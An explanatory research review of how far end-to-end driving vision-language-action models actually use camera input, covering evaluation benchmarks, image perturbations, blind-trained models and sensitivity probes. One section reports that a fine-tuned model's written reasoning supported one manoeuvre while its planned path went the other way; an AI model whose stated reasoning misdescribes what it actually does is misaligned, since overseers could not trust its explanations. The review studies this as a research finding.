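# Uneven visual grounding in end-to-end driving models: reliance on pixels, objects and scenes

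## What does it mean for a driving model to be grounded in what it sees?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path. Older systems split that job between separate programs for detecting objects, predicting traffic and planning, joined by hand-written interfaces. An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping from recorded driving. Many recent ones start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. The resulting vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, takes camera images and text and outputs a path, often with a written explanation. A driving model is visually grounded if its path depends on the visual evidence that should determine it, and changes in the right way when that evidence changes. A few experiments, most from 2026, suggest that driving VLAs are grounded in some kinds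 of visual information much more than in others.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 metres per second. The light is green, but a white van has stopped just beyond it in the car's lane, about 20 metres ahead. A pedestrian is waiting on the kerb, and another car is parked on the right shoulder.

The camera image of this moment contains several kinds of information. Pixel-level information is brightness, colour, texture, sharpness and noise, regardless of what the picture shows. Here it includes a small saturated green patch near the top and a large pale area with hard edges in the middle. Object-level information is which vehicles, people, signs and obstacles are present and where they are, such as a van in the lane 20 metres ahead. Scene-level information covers the road layout, the relations between objects, the traffic rules in force, and which objects matter for the manoeuvre.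 The right path here depends on both the green light, which permits the car to go on, and the van, which makes it dangerous to do so at the present speed.

An object's size and visibility do not determine whether it matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about driving scenes, defines relevance by the effect of removing an object. An object is "active" if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no such effect yet but a single physically possible change within half a second could give it one, as when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. Anything else in view, such as the parked car, is a "distractor". Moving the white van three metres to the right, onto the shoulder, changes it from active to a distractor, though its colour, texture and size in the image stay nearly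 the same.

### From camera image to path

Driving VLAs differ considerably in how much visual input they receive. Impromptu-VLA, an openly released model, runs on a single front-view image in some tests. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 takes four frames from each of four cameras by default, according to *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026).

A vision encoder typically cuts each image into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call a visual token. The tokens exchange information inside the encoder, so the token for a patch of white metal can come to carry information about the van around it. Another component then maps the visual tokens into the same numerical space as word tokens. Some designs add more structure, such as *OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025), which combines all camera views into a top-down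 representation and extracts one token for each road user it detects, along with tokens for the overall scene and the map. This gives object-level information its own tokens, which a plain patch encoder does not do.

The visual tokens then join the rest of the input, which includes ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration, turning rate and recent path, given as numbers or text). *Reflect-VLA* (2026) prints a prompt that combines a front-view image with the command "MOVE FORWARD", a forward velocity of 10.36, an acceleration, and three earlier positions of the car, roughly 15.7, 10.3 and 5.1 metres behind the present one. The model must plan a path for the next four seconds. It could produce a decent answer from the numbers alone by continuing in a straight line at about five metres per half-second. But the same text could accompany an empty road or a road with a van in it, and the model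 could tell them apart only by using the image.

The language model at the centre of the system processes all these tokens together. At each layer it updates every token with a weighted mixture of others. Training sets the weights, and the design does not guarantee that the visual tokens receive much weight.

A driving model has to turn its output into a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of output component in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. A model with a language head writes the path as text, one piece at a time, which is how OpenDriveVLA produces its coordinates. Other models pass their internal state to a separate decoder, which may compute the coordinates directly, pick the best of several candidate paths, or start from random noise and refine it into a path. Alpamayo 1.5 uses the refinement method to produce 64 pairs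 of acceleration and curvature values covering 6.4 seconds, or one pair for every tenth of a second.

Park and Shim (2026), in *Grounding Driving VLA via Inverse Kinematics*, compress the whole arrangement into one line:

$$\hat{T}_t = f(V_t, E_t, C_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the current visual input, $E_t$ the ego status, $C_t$ the command and $\hat{T}_t$ the planned path. A function can hardly vary with one of its arguments, so even if a model receives camera images, $\hat{T}_t$ might change little when $V_t$ does.

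### Sensitivity, grounding and use

Researchers can test grounding by altering the image and checking how the model's planned path changes. A controlled alteration at test time is called a perturbation. If it changes one element of the scene and keeps everything else the same, such as removing the van from the image of the junction, it is a counterfactual edit. A model is sensitive to an alteration if its output changes, whether or not the change is the right one. To be grounded, a model must respond correctly, and the correct response depends on the alteration.

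| What changes in the image | The planned path changes | The planned path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Something relevant: a van appears in the lane | Grounded, provided the car slows or steers clear | A failure: the car drives at the van |
| Something irrelevant: the parked car is blue instead of grey | A failure: the car reacts to paint | Grounded |

To establish grounding, an experiment needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, however large its sample. A model that braked at any disturbance would pass every test in the top row, and a model that ignored the camera would pass every test in the bottom row. Park and Shim designed a control to address this by pasting the same vehicle picture, at the same size, either onto the road or into the sky. The vehicle in the sky disturbs the image about as much as the one on the road but does not block the road.

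The top left cell requires the planned path to change in the right direction, but studies often measure only how much it changes. The distance between the paths before and after the edit has no direction, so a difference of half a metre could mean gentle braking or gentle acceleration towards the van. Telling them apart requires checking the speed, or whether the planned path still runs through the obstacle.

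A different question is what happens inside the network. Information about the van can be present in the visual tokens without having any effect on the path. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, have given this distinction its most careful treatment for driving so far. Their term "availability" means that someone can recover the hazard from the model's visual representation, at the stage before ego status enters. (They add that "perceives" in their title means this and no more; it implies no awareness.) "Action authority" means that changing the hazard, with all other inputs fixed, changes the plan:

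$$\Delta_h(e) = D\big(q(z(o_{h_1}, e)),\; q(z(o_{h_0}, e))\big)$$

The terms $o_{h_1}$ and $o_{h_0}$ stand for the camera input with and without the hazard, and $e$ for the car's recent motion. The path decoder receives the representation $z$ and generates a distribution of paths $q$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. $\Delta_h$ measures sensitivity to the hazard, which cannot by itself show that the response is correct. Cercola and colleagues therefore call authority insufficient only if the plan changes little compared with its response to some other input *and* still hits the obstacle.

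Availability needs a separate test, usually a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a fact such as "obstacle ahead" from the network's internal vectors. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle, Cercola and colleagues found that a simple probe on Alpamayo 1.5 could separate blocked roads from empty ones almost without error, while many of the model's plans still ran into the obstacle. They also checked whether the decoder was unable to produce a safe stop, and found that it could when they steered it from outside. A better encoder may help if information about the obstacle never reaches the visual tokens, but it may change nothing if the information is there and the planned path doesn't depend on it.

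The same gap appears in robot control, with the roles of the inputs reversed. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. All five encoded the written instruction, but four gave it less weight than vision whenever the goal was clear from the scene alone.

### Open loop and closed loop

All of this concerns a single plan, but a car makes a new plan many times a minute, and each one affects what its cameras record next. Open-loop evaluation leaves out this effect because it gives the model a recorded moment and compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator, so if it reacts late at one step, the van is closer in the next image.

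The standard open-loop score is displacement error (L2 or ADE in papers), the distance in metres between two paths, averaged over several time points. It measures accuracy when it compares the model's path with the human path, and sensitivity when it compares the model's plans before and after a perturbation. A small value means the plan is close to the human path in the first case, and that the perturbation barely changed the plan in the second.

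An invented example shows how average accuracy can hide a lack of grounding. Suppose the human driver at the junction braked evenly from 10 metres per second to a stop in three seconds, while a model planned to continue at the same speed. After one, two and three seconds the two paths would be about 1.7, 6.7 and 15 metres apart, an average of 7.8 metres. The error would be obvious on this scene, but if one test scene in a hundred resembles it, the failure adds less than eight centimetres to the overall average. For comparison, Park and Shim list average errors of 30 to 35 centimetres for Impromptu-VLA and OpenDriveVLA.

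Those figures come from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives that most open-loop studies use. It has 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation. Its makers designed it for tasks such as object detection, and about three-quarters of its scenarios are trivial straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark of the same name.

NAVSIM also starts from real recordings, but filters out most scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. The model makes one four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the surrounding traffic replays its recorded motion without reacting. The score reflects collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Many papers, including *VGGDrive* (2026) and one by Park and Shim, call NAVSIM closed-loop, which is misleading because the model receives no new images during those four seconds.

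*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the benchmark, in which background vehicles respond to the car, though pedestrians still follow their recorded tracks. In a new second stage, the model plans again from artificial camera views rendered in advance around the point where the human driver ended up. The views nearest to the end of the model's own first plan count most. This tests recovery from small deviations, but it still only approximates closed-loop driving. A closed-loop simulator such as HUGSIM, which *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses alongside NAVSIM, updates the car and the surrounding traffic at every step from the planner's output.

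The choice of evaluation can reverse a ranking of planners. When Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners, average displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. The planners received the true positions of road users instead of camera images, so this result is about scoring and isn't direct evidence about grounding.

### The claim and its levels

This report examines the claim that a driving model may depend on low-level cues in the image but not on its semantic content, meaning what the objects and their arrangement imply for the drive. To support this claim, an experimenter must show that the same model's planned path changes when pixel-level information changes, but does not change properly when a relevant object or relation changes. A path that runs into the van supports only the second point, and is equally consistent with a model whose output hardly depends on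 the camera.

The idea that grounding differs by level comes largely from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* by He, Lu and colleagues (2026). They degraded the input of one model, Impromptu-VLA, in several ways and reported "uneven visual grounding across abstraction levels". However, their interpretation is close to the reverse of the claim. They conclude that "low-level pixel fidelity alone is not dominant" and that safe driving in the simulator depends on forming meaningful visual representations.

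Part of the difficulty is that the levels are devised by analysts, and each study defines them differently. He and colleagues use channel, information and structure, and they class a loss of image resolution as a change in information, whereas the definitions above would place sharpness at the pixel level. Chembu and colleagues sort objects by their effect on the car. *Fine Grained Evaluation of Large Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates knowledge of traffic rules, recognition of individual elements and relations between signs. The same kind of physical alteration can also affect different levels, since a slight blur removes the lettering on the van and a strong enough blur removes the van itself.

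## How well can a model plan a path without seeing the road?

A planned path that hardly changes when the image changes is surprising only if the model needed the image to plan well. Researchers test this by removing the images, either before training or afterwards. Training and testing a model without images shows how well it can plan from its other inputs alone. If it scores well, a model with cameras could reach the same score without using them, but it may still use them. Researchers can check whether it does by removing the images from a model trained with them.

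### What the car's own motion gives away

In 2023 Zhai, Feng and colleagues introduced AD-MLP, a planner built as a multilayer perceptron (a small, simple neural network), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. Its only inputs were ego status, a navigation command and the car's past path. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) recount in *Driving on Memory* that it still reached competitive open-loop scores on nuScenes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) then found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that ego status and the command were enough for a high score, even without the past path. They also checked whether the planned paths stayed on the road and found failures that displacement error had missed.

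The usual explanation is that in most recorded driving, the car continues its current motion. Park and Shim tested this on nuScenes. For each of 6,019 validation samples, they extended the car's current speed and turning rate for three seconds and compared the resulting path with the human driver's. The average distance between the two paths was under 1 metre in about 42 percent of samples. The median was 1.29 metres, and the 90th percentile was nearly 5 metres.

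So continuing the current motion is a fair guess for only part of the data, though a large part, and it is much less accurate than OpenDriveVLA and Impromptu-VLA on the same data. A competitive blind network must therefore infer more from its inputs than a constant speed, and the extra information probably comes from the human driver. If the driver in the junction example has begun to brake for the white van, the ego status already includes the deceleration, so a blind network can continue the stop without any information about the van.

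This makes it hard to pick out the scenes where a model needs to see. Park and Shim tried to do so by labelling as vision-critical the 30 percent of samples where the constant-motion guess was worst. OpenDriveVLA's error was 0.17 metres on the easiest 30 percent and 0.43 metres on the vision-critical samples, an increase of 158 percent. The error of a variant they trained without images rose by only 95 percent. If the split picked out the scenes where sight matters most, the variant without images should have got worse by more than the one with them, but Park and Shim take the results as a sign that the split works. The split may mainly pick out moments when speed or direction is changing, which ego status also partly reveals.

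NAVSIM leaves out most scenes in which constant motion would be good enough, and on the first version of the benchmark, constant velocity scores only 20.7 out of 100. A small network that receives only ego status scores 66.4, which again shows that ego status contains much more information than constant motion uses. On version 2, Park and Shim list 64.0 for such a network, 70.2 for a camera-fed OpenDriveVLA, and 89.7 and 90.6 for the two best models. The 70.2 comes from their own rebuild of OpenDriveVLA, which has a small language model and a different vision encoder and served as a control for their design, so it is weak evidence about the released model.

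The component scores suggest that the ego-only network most lacks information about road layout. It does worst at staying on the drivable area, scoring 77.9 against 83.2 for the camera-fed rebuild and 97.8 for the best model. It scores 99.6 for obeying traffic lights, even though it cannot see them, and the best model scores 99.9. For avoiding at-fault collisions it scores 93.1, slightly above the rebuild's 92.2.

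### Driving from memory

If a car has driven a road before, it can know the layout without seeing the traffic on it. Löwens and colleagues used this to separate static from dynamic information in a camera image. Static information covers lanes, kerbs, crossings and how crowded a place usually is. Dynamic information covers the road users currently there, the colour of the light and the weather.

Löwens and colleagues built MemoryDrivoR from DrivoR, an end-to-end planner without a language model. DrivoR's vision encoder condenses the camera images from one moment into 64 tokens, which two decoders use. The first decoder proposes paths from the tokens and the ego status, the second scores them, and the planner outputs the path with the highest score. Löwens and colleagues ran the encoder over the training drives and stored each set of tokens with the car's position and heading at the time.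 MemoryDrivoR receives no image of the current scene. It retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 metres of the car, at most one from each earlier drive. A small trained module compresses each view to eight tokens, taking into account where it lies relative to the car, and the planner uses these instead of the camera's tokens.

At the junction, such a model would have information about the lanes, the crossing and the position of the traffic lights, but not about the van or whether the light is green.

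The table gives DrivoR's scores with cameras, with memory, and with neither. Higher is better, but the scales differ from row to row.

| Test | Cameras | Memory of earlier drives | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM-v2, hard two-stage test | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
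| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

(The version 2 scores come from a harder test than the one Park and Shim used, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. An ego-only network scores 14.2 on it.)

On NAVSIM, losing all sight of the current traffic lowers the score by 2.6 points on version 1 and 1.7 on version 2. Even the collision score on version 1 falls only slightly, from 99.0 to 98.3. Löwens and colleagues found that the model avoids vehicles it has no information about partly by driving cautiously and partly by using indirect hints. MemoryDrivoR drives more slowly, particularly where dense traffic is likely, so it encounters fewer vehicles in the four seconds that NAVSIM simulates. In most cases where it stopped at a red light or a crossing, the recorded car had already started braking when the test began, so the model only had to continue, with the stored crossing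 as confirmation.

These hints disappear in closed loop, because after the first step the ego status reflects the model's own driving instead of the human driver's reactions. Löwens and colleagues ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator that includes 14 NAVSIM scenes. In open loop, memory did as well as cameras (87.1 against 86.6). In closed loop, memory scored 16 points lower, although the scenes were just as short. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, removes the hints from the start because every scenario begins with the car standing still. AD-MLP completed none of these routes. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 without an infraction, including all five in a scenario where another vehicle merges from an on-ramp, which it handled by always slowing down before the merge.

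HUGSIM shows that a long closed-loop drive does not necessarily make a test demanding. MemoryDrivoR drives for up to 56 seconds per episode without camera input, yet it scores within about four points of the camera-based model, probably because the scenarios derive from just 12 mostly straight routes. It struggles most in the tests with inserted road users, where it does worse than the model with no scene information. Knowing the usual road may encourage it to drive into vehicles that are not usually there. With only 21 such tests, though, the order of the two blind models could be due to chance.

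Löwens and colleagues also tested whether camera-fed models succeed because they memorised the test locations in training. They retrained DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Leaving out two towns in Bench2Drive made almost no difference. With a detailed road map instead of the stored views, the model scored 86.6 on NAVSIM-v1, lower than with the stored views but far above the blind model's 72.9. Both results fit the view that NAVSIM mainly tests whether a planner can follow the road.

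A camera-fed planner may still use the traffic it sees, and the table contains some evidence that it does. In the RealEngine rows, which come from the same frozen models as the NAVSIM-v1 row, DrivoR with cameras beats memory by 26 points when road users appear who are not in any stored view. Collisions account for most of the gap. DrivoR had evidently learned to use some object-level information about current traffic, though its NAVSIM score could hardly reflect this.

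### Vision-language models trained blind

DrivoR has no language model, so driving VLAs may behave differently. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the same vision-language model to find out which inputs it needs to plan. They built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with labelled lanes and traffic lights. Each sample combines a grid of camera views with text inputs, which they call "priors", giving the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. The training target is the human driver's path, preceded in some versions by reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote from the true scene data.

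The main model was Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters. The table shows results for three-second plans on 14 types of scenario, with up to 200 scenarios each. The last column is the average distance between the planned path and the human one.

| What the model trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all text inputs, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
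| Images, all text inputs | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| All text inputs, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images, reasoning, text without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Images, reasoning, navigation goal only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Images, reasoning, no text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

The blind model matches the others on every measure. It also does so in the scenarios that Song and colleagues class as hard, such as lane changes and turns, where it averages 91.53 in open loop against 91.31 for the full model. A second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, gave the same result. The closed-loop test is mild because other road users do not react and the plans cover only three seconds.

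Song and colleagues give equal weight to the bottom rows, where scores collapse without the text inputs, but these rows are harder to interpret. The images are a grid of still views from around the car, which reveal little about its speed. Without knowing the speed, any planner would struggle to predict the car's position three seconds ahead, however well it understood the scene. Consistent with this, removing the car's current state causes the largest single drop. The loss is also much greater in hard scenarios (47 points in open loop) than in simple ones (18.5), many of which involve a stationary or slow car. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on text inputs when the task is difficult, but a missing speed reading would produce the same pattern. The main comparison also lacks a model trained with neither images nor text inputs, which would show how much the images contribute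 in the last row.

Training without images shows that the model can reach its score without them, but not whether a model trained with images uses them. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing the full model's images at test time with images of a contradictory scene. The open-loop score went from 92.56 to 92.36 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.27. They call the model's planning "effectively visually inert". Randomly cropping the correct images and adding noise lowered the closed-loop score slightly more, to 90.79. A model that depended on pixels but not on scene content would behave like this, although a difference of a point and a half is weak evidence.

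The scoring is another reason for caution. The open-loop score counts a three-second plan as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the human path, and it allows an average distance of up to 8 metres. A path could move by a metre or two after the swap and keep its full score. This hardly matters for the blind model, because its average distance is known to be 0.32 metres. Song and colleagues give only the scores for the swapped images, so "inert" may be too strong a word.

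### A probe for shortcuts

If the plan does not come from the images, it should react strongly to false text. Song and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no retraining. They leave the images alone and add a small false sideways velocity to the ego status, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed. They then measure how far the end of the planned path moves, compared with how far the false velocity alone would have carried the car:

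$$\mathrm{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde{p}_i\rVert}{\delta \, v_i \, T}$$

RID stands for relative intervention degree. For each of $n$ scenes, $p_i$ and $\tilde{p}_i$ are the endpoints before and after the change, $v_i$ is the speed and $T$ is the length of the plan in seconds. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the false drift is 1 metre per second, or 3 metres over three seconds. An RID of 0 means that the endpoint did not move, and an RID of 1 means that it moved by the distance the drift implies.

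In 300 scenes, a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning had an RID of 1.00 at a $\delta$ of 0.02. At a $\delta$ of 0.1, its RID was 2.17 and the endpoints moved by 5.89 metres on average. GPT-4o, which had no special training for driving, had an RID of 1.35 at the same setting.

Song and colleagues argue that a grounded model would correct the false reading, since the images show the car's true position and heading. That is a demanding standard, because a still image can show that a car is pointing straight down its lane but not whether it is drifting sideways, and a sensible planner gives weight to its speed reading. We would therefore expect an RID near 1 from a planner that relies on its instruments. Values above 2 are much harder to justify, because the path moves more than twice as far as it should even if the reading were true.

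Their second probe mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre flipped too. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction, but the planned path went the other way.

From these results, the paper proposes the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that training of this kind yields a model whose path comes mainly from the text inputs, while its written reasoning is a by-product with little influence on the path. The near-identical scores with and without reasoning support this hypothesis. So does a test that replaced the decision stated in the reasoning with an incompatible one, after which the open-loop score stayed at 92.39. The paper also reports that while the model writes out its path, its final layer gives 1.8 percent of its attention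 to image tokens and 27 percent to the text inputs. Attention is a weak indicator of influence, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning did not change this pattern. It rewarded closeness to the human driver's position and speed, which a model can achieve by extrapolating from the text.

### Switching off the cameras

The result looks quite different for four released driving VLAs. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) blanked each model's camera inputs and compared the new path with the one planned from the real images. On 799 nuScenes scenes, the paths moved by an average of 2.37 metres for AutoVLA and 2.41 metres for ORION. On 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset, they moved by an average of 2.58 metres for AutoVLA, 3.24 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and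 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. These distances are between two plans by the same model, so they measure how sensitive its planning is to the camera images.

All four models therefore respond to visual input, which rules out the general claim that driving VLAs plan without their cameras. This does not refute Song and colleagues, who tested models they had fine-tuned themselves and mostly measured scores. A shift of 2.4 metres could have little effect on their open-loop score.

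Manalu and colleagues use the blanking result as a yardstick for each model, comparing it with the effects of editing the model's reasoning or removing single objects from the images. The result works well as a yardstick but is much weaker evidence of scene understanding, because the model has probably never seen anything like a blank frame in training. Training has not determined what the network should output for the tokens such a frame produces, and they may disturb its internal state in ways unrelated to missing vehicles or lanes. A model that had correctly identified the van would change its path when the image went blank, but so would one that had learned only to associate a bright, detailed image with higher speed. The same problem arises when He and colleagues remove the image from Impromptu-VLA altogether.

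The end of Alpamayo 1.5's 6.4-second path moved by 9.26 metres on average. If that shift was entirely along the road, it would take a difference in acceleration of only about 0.45 metres per second squared, roughly what a driver gets by easing off the accelerator. Stopping for the van within 20 metres, instead of driving on at 10 metres per second, would move the end of the path by 44 metres. Most recorded scenes call for no such stop, which keeps the average down, so the average cannot show whether the cameras mattered in the few scenes that required one.

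Song and colleagues replaced the image with a real one from another drive, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. Because the new image still shows an ordinary road, a shift in the planned path is easier to attribute to the change in content. The replacement also has to call for a different manoeuvre, and the experimenter has to measure the path as well as the score. For example, a model shown an empty junction in place of a blocked one should plan to speed up.

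## What happens when the image is blurred, thinned out or scrambled?

Blanking or swapping an image removes everything it shows at once. Partial damage can reveal more, because blur should impair a model that uses fine detail, while scrambling the positions of objects should impair one that uses those positions. In a study accepted for publication by a 2026 IEEE conference on transportation systems, He and colleagues applied 15 alterations to the input of one driving VLA and tested each in open and closed loop.

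### Fifteen alterations to one model

The model was the released three-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA. Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Impromptu VLA*, trained it from Qwen2.5-VL, first on about 80,000 driving clips of unusual situations, such as unclear road edges and temporary traffic rules, and then on nuScenes. At each time step, it receives one front-view image and a text prompt with ego status and the car's motion over the last three seconds. In their tests, He and colleagues changed only the image or its tokens, without retraining the model, and sorted the changes into three levels.

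The channel-level tests either replaced the image with random noise of the same size or left it out, so the model planned from text alone.

At the information level, He and colleagues reduced visual detail in two ways. Downsampling blurs the image by shrinking it by 50, 75 or 90 percent and enlarging it again. If 90 percent applies to each side, a nuScenes image of 1,600 by 900 pixels keeps only as much detail as one of 160 by 90, and a car 60 pixels wide shrinks to 6 before the enlargement. Token pruning keeps the image sharp but discards 50, 75 or 90 percent of the visual tokens after the encoder produces them. The researchers pruned tokens at random and also with FastV, a method for speeding up vision-language models that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention.

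Structure-level perturbations keep all the visual tokens but scramble their positions. Each visual token enters the language model with an index for its position in the image. Global shuffling randomly reorders the tokens' contents and leaves the indices in order, while positional shuffling reorders only the indices. Block-wise shuffling moves blocks of neighbouring tokens as units, with a smaller block size (block-4) and a larger one (block-8).

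He and colleagues express the effect of an alteration as a relative change in score:

$$D = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{|s_0|}$$

Here $s_0$ is the model's benchmark score with the clean image and $s_1$ is its score with the altered image, with the text input unchanged. They call $D$ a measure of dependency, but it compares scores rather than paths. A model could plan a very different path after an alteration and still have a $D$ of zero if the new path were as far from the human one as the old path was.

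### Near-collisions in a simulator

The open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the human one at one, two and three seconds on nuScenes. (He and colleagues name the "NavTest" split, which in *RAF-VLA* (2026) belongs to NAVSIM. Their error for the clean image is close to other published figures for this model on nuScenes, so the name is probably a slip.)

The closed-loop tests use a simulator built for dangerous situations, which ordinary recordings rarely contain. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 nuScenes drives into near-collisions modelled on European safety tests for new cars. A neural renderer, a network trained on a drive's recorded images, produces camera views from positions the car never occupied and can place other vehicles in new positions. At each step the simulator renders an image, the driving model plans a path,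 and a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.

In every scenario, the car will collide with another vehicle in about four seconds if it holds its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, approaches head-on after drifting into that lane, or crosses from the side. The van at the junction would be a stationary scenario with more warning. A car moving at 10 metres per second would cover 40 metres in four seconds, and it can stop within that distance by braking gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared. The head-on scenarios are harder because braking only softens the impact, so the car has to steer away.

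Each run receives a score out of five:

$$\mathrm{NNS} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if no collision occurs} \\ 4 \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed relative to the other vehicle, and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the car had done nothing. A car that approaches the van at 10 metres per second and hits it at 6 scores 1.6. He and colleagues added a rule that a run scores zero if the car leaves the drivable area. They ran each scenario 30 times with small random variations.

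| Level | Alteration | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| Channel | Random noise as the image | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% | 5.4% |
| Channel | No image | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| Information | Downsampling, 50% | 0.316 m (+1.6%) | 1.473 (−5.3%) | 78.0% | 0.9% |
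| Information | Downsampling, 75% | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.132 (−27.2%) | 83.9% | 1.9% |
| Information | Downsampling, 90% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Information | Random pruning, 50% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.362 (−12.4%) | 81.0% | 0.7% |
| Information | Random pruning, 75% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.397 (−10.2%) | 78.5% | 1.9% |
| Information | Random pruning, 90% | 0.322 m (+3.5%) | 1.396 (−10.2%) | 78.8% | 1.4% |
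| Information | FastV pruning, 50% | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.284 (−17.4%) | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| Information | FastV pruning, 75% | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.478 (−5.0%) | 77.9% | 1.0% |
| Information | FastV pruning, 90% | 0.329 m (+5.8%) | 1.456 (−6.4%) | 75.5% | 0.7% |
| Structure | Global shuffling | 0.318 m (+2.2%) | 1.446 (−7.0%) | 78.0% | 1.2% |
| Structure | Positional shuffling | 0.317 m (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4% | 0.7% |
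| Structure | Block-4 shuffling | 0.322 m (+3.5%) | 1.538 (−1.1%) | 76.4% | 1.7% |
| Structure | Block-8 shuffling | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% | 1.7% |

In open loop, altering the image increases the error only slightly. The largest increase, 2.2 centimetres, occurs when the image is removed. Without the image, Impromptu-VLA plans about as accurately as Ego-MLP, a small network without camera input, for which Chi and colleagues list an error of 0.35 metres.

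Closed-loop scores vary much more, and He and colleagues conclude that closed-loop safety is considerably more sensitive to visual damage. The blur results clearly support this, since downsampling by 90 percent increases the collision rate by 11 percent in relative terms and the open-loop error by only 2.6 percent. Support from the missing-image results depends on the measure. The closed-loop score falls by 14.6 percent, but the collision rate rises by only 3.5 percent in relative terms, about half the relative increase in open-loop error.

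The most harmful alterations also differ between the two tests. Downsampling by 90 percent is among the milder alterations in open loop but the worst in closed loop. Block-8 shuffling causes the third-largest open-loop error, yet it is the only alteration that raises the closed-loop score. Across all 15 alterations, a larger open-loop error tends to go with a slightly better closed-loop score (a correlation of about 0.3). If both tests measured the same damage, the correlation should be strongly negative.

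A separate experiment on Impromptu-VLA supports the open-loop numbers. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDriveVLA*, pruned its tokens on 6,019 nuScenes samples. When FastV discarded 75 percent of the tokens, the average error rose from 31.8 to 33.1 centimetres, or 3.8 percent, close to the 3.9 percent in the table. This small increase barely reflects the change in collisions, as the share of plans that hit something within three seconds rose from 0.60 to 0.79 percent, or from about 36 samples to about 48.

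The same experiment tested a pruning method that favours tokens showing road users, roads, signs and barriers. At 75 percent, it improved on FastV by only 4 millimetres. Open-loop accuracy may hardly depend on these objects, or the tokens that FastV keeps may already contain enough information about them.

### How far does the path move?

The open-loop errors compare each plan with the human path. They do not directly give the distance between the plan with the image and the plan without it, but they do limit it. Let $h$ be the human driver's position at some moment, $a$ the position planned with the image and $b$ the position planned without it. By the triangle inequality, going from $a$ to $b$ directly cannot be longer than going by way of $h$:

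$$\lVert a - b \rVert \;\le\; \lVert a - h \rVert + \lVert h - b \rVert$$

This holds for every sample and time point, so it also holds for the averages. Removing the image therefore moves the path by at most 0.311 + 0.333 = 0.644 metres on average. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.333 − 0.311 = 0.022 metres.

Even the upper limit for Impromptu-VLA is low compared with other models that have a similar figure. When Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of AutoVLA and ORION on nuScenes scenes, the planned paths moved by about 2.4 metres. Impromptu-VLA appears much less sensitive to losing its image, although the plans may differ in length and a blank image is not the same as no image.

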